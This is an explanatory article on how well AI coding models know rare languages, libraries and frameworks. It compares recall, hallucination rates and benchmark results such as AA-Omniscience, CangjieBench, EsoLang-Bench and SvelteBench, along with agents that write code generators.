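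Version numbers are a poor guide to cutoffs. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 about a month apart in late 2025, but their stated cutoffs, September 2024 and August 2025, are eleven months apart. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, although it presented Gemini 3 Pro as a new generation.

More recent models have cutoffs much closer to their release. Artificial Analysis' specifications page *GPT-6 Astra* lists an April 2026 cutoff for that model, which OpenAI released in September. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. If a library changed in 2025, it helps to check each version's cutoff before comparing them, since that alone could decide which one knows the new interface.

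### What tuning adds

After pre-training, developers often tune a model on programming tasks. The model attempts a task, tests grade the result, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. The model can learn to search a codebase before editing it, read error messages properly, and rerun the tests after a change, which raises its scores on coding benchmarks. But this training teaches only the platform facts that its tasks involve. If no task uses a certain laboratory instrument, the model learns nothing new about that instrument's functions. The seven Qwen checkpoints in the Django study, for example, improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified but barely improved at writing other Django methods.

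Developers can also tune a model directly on facts, though this seems inefficient. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tuned a model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions whose answers were new to it. It learned the new answers much more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers about facts it had previously gotten right.

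A more reliable way to add facts is to do more pre-training on a large amount of text. A developer can continue pre-training an existing model on newer or more specialized material, or train a larger model from scratch. Either could unintentionally add knowledge of a rare platform because the text happens to include the platform's manual. Developers seldom disclose which they did for a given release, so a buyer has to judge from tests of recall.

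### AA-Omniscience, a test of recall

The most useful of these tests is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then removed any that were ambiguous or too easy.

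One software question asks which value of Python's `-X` option has the same effect as setting the `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX` environment variable. The answer is `pycache_prefix=PATH`. Another asks which release of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first let a certain function accept an empty list. The answer is 1.5.0, and a model that answers "1.5" gets no credit.

The test is closed-book. The prompt asks for just the answer and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. A second model then sorts each reply into one of four groups: correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from these counts:

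$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from -100 to 100. A model that declines every question scores zero.

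The test uses published facts with short, definite answers, so it can't measure knowledge of private company frameworks or undocumented platform behaviour. The paper's software examples are also obscure details of Python and JavaScript, which are very well-known platforms.

Artificial Analysis breaks down the software results by programming language, but its chart colours each model relative to the others in that language, so it can't show whether models know less about one language than another. The few published numbers suggest that the differences between languages matter. The news site Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 on the index for Python and Gemini 3 Pro scored 34, but that Gemini led by 56 to 50 for JavaScript. Aigazine is a secondary source and neither language is rare, but a programmer who used an overall score to choose between the two models could easily have picked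 the wrong one for their language.

### From 39% to 79% in a year

Recall has improved a great deal since the test began. The table lists the models with the highest accuracy at successive points.

| Period | Model | Test version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025, at launch | Grok 4 and GPT-5 | v1 | 39% |
| Later in November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | about 53% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% |
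| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% |

The Gemini figure comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which put the model 14 points above Grok 4. The last row is from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a new, 3,000-question version of the test. According to Artificial Analysis, this version removes questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and adds new ones. The 67% and the 79% are therefore not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new version, so the higher figure is probably not due to an easier test.

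Later cutoffs, a possible alternative to better recall, explain very little of the rise on the first version of the test, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information first published in 2025. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate than Grok 4 when the test launched, so its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, gained at least 14 points with the same cutoff.

Developers could have trained on the 600 published questions, but those were only a tenth of the test. A model that started at 39% and memorized all of them would gain about six points, and the actual rise was 28 points.

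The starting figure may also be somewhat too low. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on the leading models of 2025 and used the results to keep the set difficult. This selection lowers those models' scores more than the scores of later models, which have different gaps. It might explain part of the first big jump, but hardly the steady gains after it.

A model can also raise its accuracy by guessing more, because some guesses are right. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Artificial Analysis (2026) links the higher hallucination rate to Fable 5.1 attempting more of the questions (93.4%). By the formulas above, Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more correct answers and about 18 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than Fable 5, so it may have guessed more without knowing anything new.

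Over the whole period, though, wrong answers fell from about 49 of every 100 questions for GPT-5 in November 2025 to about 24 for Fable 5.1. Greater willingness to guess can't produce both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

Even a minor release can bring a real gain in recall. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after only seven days. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the newer model's accuracy is 8 points higher and that its hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. OpenAI almost certainly didn't pre-train a large model in a week, but the two models may have been trained more than a week apart, so we can't tell from the release date or version number where the extra recall came from.

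Size probably accounts for much of the overall improvement. Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size. Commercial developers rarely publish that number, so outsiders can't check whether the same holds for successive versions of Claude or GPT. Extra thinking time makes much less difference. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77% at its high effort setting and 79% at its maximum, which makes sense if a model can't deduce a name it never learned.

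High general ability doesn't guarantee good recall either. Jackson and colleagues compared their results with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which at the time included LiveCodeBench and two other programming tests. They found that gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on recall. Its accuracy was similar to the 16% of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, and it guessed far more often. A programmer using an unusual library would have learned very little about the model's recall from its reasoning and coding scores.

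### Guessing and abstaining

The leading models of late 2026 differ much more in how often they guess than in how much they know. The table uses version 1.1 of the test. The hallucination rates for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the published scores and the formulas.

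| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ~57% | ~12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 59% | ~12 to 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~65% | 50% | ~17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | ~5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | ~2 |

A hallucination rate of 59% means that when GPT-6.2 Astra did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. People often misread the rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers in total than Opus 5.5, despite its higher rate, because it knows so much. On a platform that neither model knows well, that advantage would disappear and the rate would matter far more. If Astra and Carbon could each recall only 10% of the facts about a niche library and guessed at the same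 rates as in the table, Astra would be wrong on about 53 of every 100 questions and Carbon on about 10. These figures are rough illustrations, because nobody has shown that the rates stay the same on harder material.

Organizations also use "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model at maximum effort.

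The tendency to guess can change a lot between versions, and even between settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. If a user sees fewer invented function names after an upgrade, the reason may be that the new model declines to answer more often, even though it has no more knowledge of the library than the old one.

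Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $k$, and declining is worth 0. If a model's chance of being right is $q$, a guess pays off on average when

$$q - k(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

On a test that counts only correct answers, $k$ is 0 and a model should always guess. Jackson and colleagues, citing Kalai's group, say this kind of scoring trains models to be overconfident. Their index sets $k$ to 1, so a model should guess when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 95% sure before answering.

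The harm from wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Per 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but about 12 more wrong ones. Opus is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 60% as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true when an error message exposes every mistake immediately, but it is much less likely when mistakes produce no error message.

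### What a wrong guess does to code

Take an invented Python package, `pumpkit`, which controls a laboratory pump. A scientist wants a flow of 5 millilitres per minute. The package expects microlitres, which are a thousand times smaller, so the correct line is `pump.set_rate(5000)`. A model that has never seen the package could plausibly write any of these:

```python
pump.set_flow_rate(5)   # stops with an error
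pump.flow_rate = 5      # runs, but changes nothing
pump.set_rate(5)        # runs a thousand times too slowly
```

The first line uses a function that doesn't exist, so Python stops there with an `AttributeError`, and the programmer or the agent can look for the right name. This is the least harmful of the three guesses, although the error appears only when somebody runs that part of the program.

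The second line may cause no error. Unless a class forbids it, Python lets a program attach a new value to an object under any name, so the line stores the number 5 where nothing reads it. The pump stays at its default speed.

In the third line, the model has guessed the function's name correctly but the unit wrongly. An agent can also produce this line while fixing the first one. It sees the error, finds `set_rate` in a list of functions, and changes the name but not the 5. The program then runs without errors, but the experiment gets a thousandth of the liquid it needs.

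Automatic tests may miss all three. Programmers often test such code with a stand-in object instead of the instrument, and Python's standard `Mock` object accepts any function name by default, so even a call to `set_flow_rate` would pass.

A model that abstained would say that it doesn't know what `pumpkit` calls this function or which unit the function expects. The scientist could then take a minute to find the right page of the manual and paste it into the next prompt. But the AA-Omniscience prompt includes an explicit invitation to admit ignorance, and a request for a working pump program normally doesn't, so models may well guess more often in ordinary programming than on the test.

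## How do models score on rare languages and frameworks without an agent's tools?

To write a working program in an unfamiliar language, a model needs to know dozens of facts, such as how to open a loop, how to declare a variable and what the standard library functions are called, whereas a question about a Python setting takes only one. One wrong guess often breaks the program. Several groups have tested models on this without letting them search, open files or run code whenever they choose. Most of these tests pose the same problems in several languages, so the algorithm stays the same.

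### Gains in Python and in eleven other languages

LiveCodeBench grades only Python code. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 12 popular languages. A contest program reads its input as text and prints an answer, so the same hidden tests can grade a solution in any language. The researchers ran 24 openly available models on problems that appeared between February and May 2025, and averaged each score over ten runs.

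The study includes the April 2025 versions of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, and their July 2025 updates. The table gives each version's pass@1 in per cent.

| Language | Larger model | Change | Smaller model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 58.9 → 74.0 | +15.1 | 55.0 → 64.0 | +9.0 |
| C++ | 58.3 → 75.8 | +17.5 | 51.5 → 65.7 | +14.2 |
| Java | 55.0 → 73.9 | +18.9 | 50.6 → 62.4 | +11.8 |
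| C# | 51.0 → 66.5 | +15.5 | 43.9 → 56.5 | +12.6 |
| JavaScript | 50.0 → 67.0 | +17.0 | 49.9 → 51.9 | +2.0 |
| TypeScript | 48.8 → 62.5 | +13.7 | 48.2 → 46.5 | -1.7 |
| Go | 48.7 → 56.7 | +8.0 | 36.9 → 44.1 | +7.2 |
| PHP | 48.4 → 69.0 | +20.6 | 48.0 → 58.8 | +10.8 |
| Kotlin | 47.5 → 67.7 | +20.2 | 44.3 → 50.6 | +6.3 |
| Ruby | 46.6 → 49.4 | +2.8 | 46.8 → 42.1 | -4.7 |
| Rust | 40.7 → 47.7 | +7.0 | 38.4 → 51.7 | +13.3 |
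| Scala | 33.6 → 57.6 | +24.0 | 32.2 → 43.6 | +11.4 |

The larger model gained 15.1 points in Python and an average of 15.0 in the other eleven languages. The smaller model gained 9.0 in Python and an average of 7.6 in the others. On average, most of the improvement carried over to the other languages, a much better result than that of the SWE-bench-tuned checkpoints on Django.

The average is of little use to someone who works in one language, though. The larger model improved most in Scala, where it had been weakest, and hardly changed in Ruby. Scores varied by roughly two to five points from run to run, so chance could explain the smaller model's drop in TypeScript, but it is a less likely explanation for the drop in Ruby. A Ruby programmer who upgraded the smaller model because of the Python score would probably have got a slightly worse model for this kind of problem.

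Developers can also raise a model's Python score without improving it much in other languages. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solves 64.4% of the problems in Python but only 2.8% in Rust, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 solves 66.3% and 63.1%. Ivanova and colleagues attribute such gaps to training that did not deliberately include other languages.

None of the 12 languages is rare, and contest problems require little use of libraries. These results give some evidence about carry-over between well-documented languages, but they don't show what happens when the training text has almost nothing on a language.

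### Languages with almost no public code

Gleam and MoonBit are general-purpose languages whose first stable versions came out in 2024. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated three sets of function-writing problems into both languages and compared models' scores with their scores on the same problems in seven better-known languages. The table gives pass@1 for two OpenAI models in five of the nine languages on the hardest set, which has 227 problems.

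| Language | Public GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

GPT-4o and o3-mini have the same training cutoff, October 2023, but o3-mini is newer and OpenAI built it for step-by-step reasoning. Across the seven better-known languages and three problem sets, o3-mini beat GPT-4o in 18 of 21 comparisons, but it lost five of six on Gleam and MoonBit. Its stronger programming helped even in Racket, which isn't a mainstream language, but not in Gleam or MoonBit, which its training text barely contained. The two aren't successive versions of one model, so some of the difference may come from how OpenAI built them.

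Syntax was the main obstacle. Syntax errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit, and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In better-known languages, they usually made up less than 10% of failures, with Java the main exception.

The models scored somewhat higher on the two easier sets, at most 20%, partly because some of those problems need no knowledge of the language. For example, one asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt supplies the first line of the function, and the rest, `return l * l * l`, is valid in many languages.

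Giagnorio and colleagues also tested whether more text would help. They continued pre-training two open Qwen models on the text they could collect, about 28 million tokens (short pieces of text) for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. Scores on the hardest set rose to around 15%. Adding the changes that turn a base Qwen model into one that follows instructions raised them above 25%. That is still low compared with Python scores, but the amount of added data was tiny by pre-training standards.

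These percentages are outdated because all four models in the main comparison are from 2024 or early 2025. Gleam has also become more common on GitHub, growing from 560 repositories before March 2024 to 2,900 by July 2025, so a model with a 2026 cutoff may have seen several times as much Gleam code as these models could have. A language can therefore become less obscure from one model version to the next without any change in the developer's methods.

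### Cangjie with and without a syntax sheet

Cangjie is a newer example with many more potential users. It appeared in 2024 as the native language for apps on HarmonyOS, an operating system that runs on hundreds of millions of devices. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CangjieBench by translating 248 Python tasks by hand. Of these, 164 require a single function and 84 require a whole class (a group of related functions and data).

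The researchers first gave six models only the task description, then repeated the test with a syntax sheet in the prompt. The sheet covers 20 topics, such as loops, strings and how to declare variables, in 2,146 tokens, or a few pages of text.

| Model | Task only | With syntax sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.8% | 33.9% |
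| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0% | 30.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 2.0% | 24.6% |

Kimi-K2 was three times as successful as GPT-5 from memory, but GPT-5 was ahead by almost ten points when both had the sheet. Kimi-K2 had better recall of Cangjie, while GPT-5 was better at applying the rules once they were supplied. A programmer who planned to paste in a reference page would have picked the wrong model by looking at the unaided scores.

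Without the sheet, the models mostly used the syntax of other languages. About 84% of the failures contained syntax that Cangjie's compiler rejects, such as Python's `if x > 0:` where Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. Almost every program that compiled also passed its tests, so the models evidently knew how to solve the problems.

The syntax sheet cut total failures across the six models from 1,414 to 944. Based on the published shares, failures from using another language's syntax fell from nearly 1,200 to under 300, while failures from invented or misused library functions rose from about 175 to about 325. The rise probably comes from the counting method rather than from the models getting worse at using the library. Cheng and colleagues counted only the first error in each program, so a syntax error could hide a later library error. Anyone who supplies a syntax guide for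 a rare language can expect more library errors to appear as syntax errors decline.

GPT-5's score with the sheet fell from 50.4% to 37.9% when the prompt also included a correct Python solution to translate. A smaller share of its programs compiled, so the Python solution seems to have led the model to write code that was more like Python.

A model can also solve some tasks that it fails on the first try. With the sheet, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the function tasks on the first try and 96.3% in at least one of ten tries. On the class tasks, it solved 23.8% on the first try and 42.9% in at least one of ten. The model often had enough information to write correct Cangjie but did so only some of the time. The extra tries help only if the user has tests that can identify a working program.

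Cheng and colleagues compared six different models, not successive versions of one model. But the gap between GPT-5's two scores, about 46 points, is larger than any gain from the two Qwen updates in Multi-LCB. For a language this new, a few pages of reference text can affect scores more than the choice of model.

### Five languages designed to be difficult

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, went much further from ordinary programming. They used five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and almost nobody uses for work:

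- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and the computer can travel through them in any direction.
- Whitespace gives meaning only to spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds every program by combining a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

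The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The easiest include adding two integers, and the hardest need classic algorithms with a lot of bookkeeping. A program counts as correct only if it prints exactly the right output in all six tests. The best of the five models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than nine (11.2%) in any of the esoteric languages.

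Every prompt in the test included the language's documentation. One condition added three solved examples, which raised the average score by only 0.8 points. Other conditions allowed up to five rounds in which the model submitted a program, received the interpreter's error messages and the actual and expected outputs, and tried again. Unlike a full coding agent, the models could not search the web or run their own experiments.

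The table shows how many of the 80 problems GPT-5.4, the model with the top score, solved with and without that feedback.

| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Documentation only | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2 | 9 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | 2 |

The models solved some problems from the easiest level but none from the other three in any of the five languages, even with feedback.

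The failures were of two kinds, which a one-line Brainfuck program can illustrate:

```
,>,<[->+<]>.
```

This program is meant to add two numbers. It reads one character into the first memory cell and another into the second, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches 0, and prints the second. But the cells hold character codes, which are 50 and 51 for the characters 2 and 3, so the program gets 101 and prints the letter `e`. A correct program has to convert the characters to numbers first and convert the answer back. This is a logic error, which the interpreter doesn't report because every command in the line is valid.

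Some of GPT-5.4's programs had syntax errors that kept them from running. It put visible characters into Whitespace programs, and in Shakespeare it let the play's characters speak before introducing them. When it had only the documentation, 70–100% of its attempts in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare failed before running. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% had syntax errors, while 35–60% had logic errors.

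Sharma and Chopra link the two patterns to scarce training text. With very little of it, they say, a model can't learn a language's grammar, and with a bit more it learns the grammar but not how to express an algorithm. The repository counts fit this explanation only loosely, since Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet the models did far better at it. A language's design clearly matters too, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of an unusual design from the effect of rarity.

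The Cangjie results suggest that models struggle with esoteric languages in large part because those languages are so unlike conventional ones. Given a few pages of rules, GPT-5 rose from 4.8% to 50.4% in Cangjie, a new language with conventional loops, functions and classes. The later GPT-5.4 scored only 2.5% in Brainfuck, even with full documentation. The problems differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but EsoLang-Bench probably overstates how much trouble a model would have with a niche Python library, where only the names and the rules of use are new.

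These results are also weak evidence of progress, because the five models came from four developers and none is the direct successor of another. The closest comparison over time is between OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026. With documentation only, o4-mini solved eight of the 400 combinations of problem and language, and GPT-5.4 solved six. With feedback, they solved 13 and 17. Scores on other benchmarks rose over those eleven months, while scores on this one changed little. But with so few successes, a handful of lucky or unlucky programs can decide which model scores higher.

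### SvelteBench and the other end of the scale

SvelteBench has the opposite problem, because so many models now get everything right. Svelte is a framework for building web pages, and its version 5 replaced much of the syntax that programmers had used before. A counter that also shows twice its value changed like this:

```js
// Svelte 4
let count = 0;
$: double = count * 2;

// Svelte 5
let count = $state(0);
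const double = $derived(count * 2);
```

Svelte 5's new keywords, which begin with a dollar sign, are called runes. In *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*, Khromov (2025) explains that runes were poorly represented in training data and that most models struggled with them, which is why Khromov built the benchmark.

Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench* describes each task as a written request for a component (a small working piece of a web page) with automatic tests of the result. There are nine tasks, and in the May 2025 results each model tried every task ten times. Built At Lightspeed's *Svelte Bench* lists adding a documentation file to the prompt as an optional feature, so two SvelteBench scores are comparable only if both runs used the same documentation, if any.

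The prompts for the May 2025 SvelteBench results included an abridged Svelte manual. Even with it, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 77% over the nine tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83%. Both had perfect scores on five basic tasks. The difference came mainly from a task on snippets, which are reusable blocks of page content. Sonnet passed that task in six of ten attempts and Haiku in none.

All seven models in that run, from three companies, failed all ten attempts at a task called "inspect". Its name matches `$inspect`, a rune that prints a value whenever it changes. The manual in the prompt explains `$state`, `$derived` and several other runes, but not `$inspect`. That would explain all 70 failures, since the models had neither learned what the rune does nor been told. However, the task may also have been faulty. *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench*, a developer's blog post, quotes the benchmark's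 own note that the task has "known correctness issues".

The same post reports that the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed "inspect" 40% of the time and that Claude Opus 4.5 passed all nine tasks on every attempt. Within about a year, the Claude family went from failing on part of the new syntax to a perfect score. This improvement helps anyone who writes Svelte 5, but its cause is uncertain because Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are different sizes of model, the later ones had more Svelte 5 code to learn from, and the benchmark's tasks are public.

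As of December 2026, about 39 models have a score of 100%, and some newer models score slightly below older ones. Neither fact ranks the current versions. With ten attempts at nine tasks, a model needs 90 successes in a row for a perfect score. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of attempts, and that attempts are independent of each other. Its chance of a perfect score is then

$$0.99^{90} \approx 0.40$$

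A model of this kind would score below 100% more often than it scored 100%. If two equally good models took the test, about half the time only one of them would score 100%, and the newer one could easily be the one that fell short.

A perfect score is also weak evidence that a model makes no mistakes in Svelte. A model that fails 3% of the time would still pass all 90 attempts in about 6% of runs. The attempts cover only nine small tasks, one of which is a counter with two buttons, so two models with perfect scores may differ widely on the rest of Svelte.

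Scores also depend on what is counted. In January 2026, Svelte (2026) reported a headline score of 91% for GLM-4.7-FlashX on SvelteBench 2.0, which is the share of individual checks the model passed (20 of 22). It completed seven of the nine tasks, or 78%. The model could also consult a documentation server, and the prompt for the counter task included the test code. These differences don't make the result wrong, but they mean it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

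### One model's knowledge of Git

A test of a single tool can cover obscure features that a language benchmark misses. GitKraken, which makes Git software, runs such a test on Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Nearly every programmer uses Git, but its rarer commands are easy to get wrong. According to GitKraken's *Anthropic / claude-opus-4.8*, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 188 of 204 items (92.2%) at the "xhigh" setting, which gives the model extra time to reason. The input averaged about 240 tokens per item, too little to contain much documentation.

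The weakest area was cleaning up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), where Opus 4.8 passed 58.3% of items. Opus 4.8 also missed some rebasing items, which involve moving a series of changes onto a new starting point.

GitKraken also reports that the same model passed 182 of 204 items (89.2%) at the higher "max" setting. Its score on cherry-picking, which copies a single change from one branch to another, fell from 83.3% to 58.3%. More reasoning may have lowered its scores, but each figure comes from one run, and chance could easily produce an overall gap of six items.

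The answer format had an effect of similar size. When the test required answers in a fixed JSON structure at the max setting, Opus 4.8 passed 12 items that it had failed in plain text and failed four that it had passed, so 16 results changed with the same model version. A three-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on such a test would mean very little without several runs of each, at the same setting and in the same format.

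## Can documentation, search and running code replace missing knowledge?

A few pages of syntax made GPT-5 far better at Cangjie, so a model can use facts it never learned in training if someone supplies them. A coding agent may be able to get those facts itself by opening a manual, searching a library's source code, or running a short program to see what happens. For a programmer working on an obscure platform, a new version that is good at finding such facts could be more useful than one that remembers more.

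### Six agents and four esoteric languages

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the problems from EsoLang-Bench in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. Each agent had a short reference card for the language and a folder where it could save files and reuse them later. It worked through 80 problems per language like this:

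1. The agent reads the problem and writes a program.
2. It runs the program as often as it likes, on inputs it makes up, and sees the output and any error messages.
3. It submits the program to six hidden tests and learns how many passed, but not what the inputs or correct outputs were. It has three submissions, and one of them must pass all six tests.

The table compares the results with the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which came from the developers and Vals AI.

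| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average over the four languages | Brainfuck problems solved (of 80) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 78.2% | 99.7% | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% | 4 |

The six agents' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, yet Opus solved five times as many Brainfuck problems as Sonnet. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the number of problems each agent solved changed by at most two in two repeat sessions.

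The lowest score may come from an older model than K2.5, because the paper's settings list the Kimi model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier release. The other five agents' scores still span 75 points.

GPT-5.4 had solved only five of these Brainfuck problems in the original EsoLang-Bench, with documentation and up to five rounds of feedback. The reasoning settings may have differed between the two tests, but the same model's rise from 5 to 79 suggests that unlimited runs and a place to save work helped a great deal.

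### Programs that write programs

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing code in the language by hand and instead wrote Python programs that generated it. The prompt did not suggest this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

On the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character program by hand that failed the hidden tests. It then switched to writing a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed all six tests.

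Brainfuck has no names for its memory cells. To reach a cell, the programmer has to count how many steps to the left or right it is, and a small change in one place can make every later count wrong. A generator can do this counting. A minimal version looks like this:

```python
code, pos = "", 0

def go(cell):
    global code, pos
    code += ">" * (cell - pos) + "<" * (pos - cell)
    pos = cell

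def add(src, dst):
    global code
    go(src); code += "[-"
    go(dst); code += "+"
    go(src); code += "]"
```

The function `go` tracks the current cell and writes the number of arrows needed to reach another, so the agent doesn't have to count them. If the program is at cell 0, `add(0, 1)` produces `[->+<]`, the same loop as in the faulty addition program shown earlier, and `add(0, 7)` produces a version with seven arrows each way.

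Opus built up a file of such functions for copying cells, comparing values, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, and reused it for the rest of the session. When a generated program failed, Opus fixed the generator and regenerated the program. GPT-5.4's generator had much the same design.

Sharma and colleagues then told the two agents to write the languages directly, without generator programs. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The researchers enforced the ban by also removing the command shell, so some of the drop may come from losing the shell's other uses. But the agents kept most of their success when they had to write the generators in another familiar language. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

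The agents needed only a little knowledge of Brainfuck and could do the difficult work in Python, which they knew well. This approach suits Brainfuck because the whole language has only eight commands. But writing Python can't supply missing facts about a laboratory pump, such as which unit its flow function expects.

### Written advice and working code

Weaker agents might do badly because they don't think of writing a generator, or because they can't write a good one. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them a written summary of the strategy. In a second test, the agents also got a small library of working helper code, taken mainly from Opus's sessions. The library contained general tools but no solutions to the benchmark's problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

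| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice alone hardly helped any of the models. With the helper code, Sonnet matched Opus's own Brainfuck score and GPT-5.4 mini came close, but Haiku could not use the code.

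More chances to experiment didn't help Haiku either. As the researchers raised the limit on runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus solved more problems in both languages, while Haiku stayed near the bottom. An older or cheaper model may therefore gain little from a test environment that greatly helps a stronger one.

The experiment suggests that, for a company with a private framework, a folder of tested helper functions could help an agent more than a page of guidance. Because these helpers can close a gap of 52 problems, it also makes sense to compare model versions with the helpers in place.

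### Which documentation helps most

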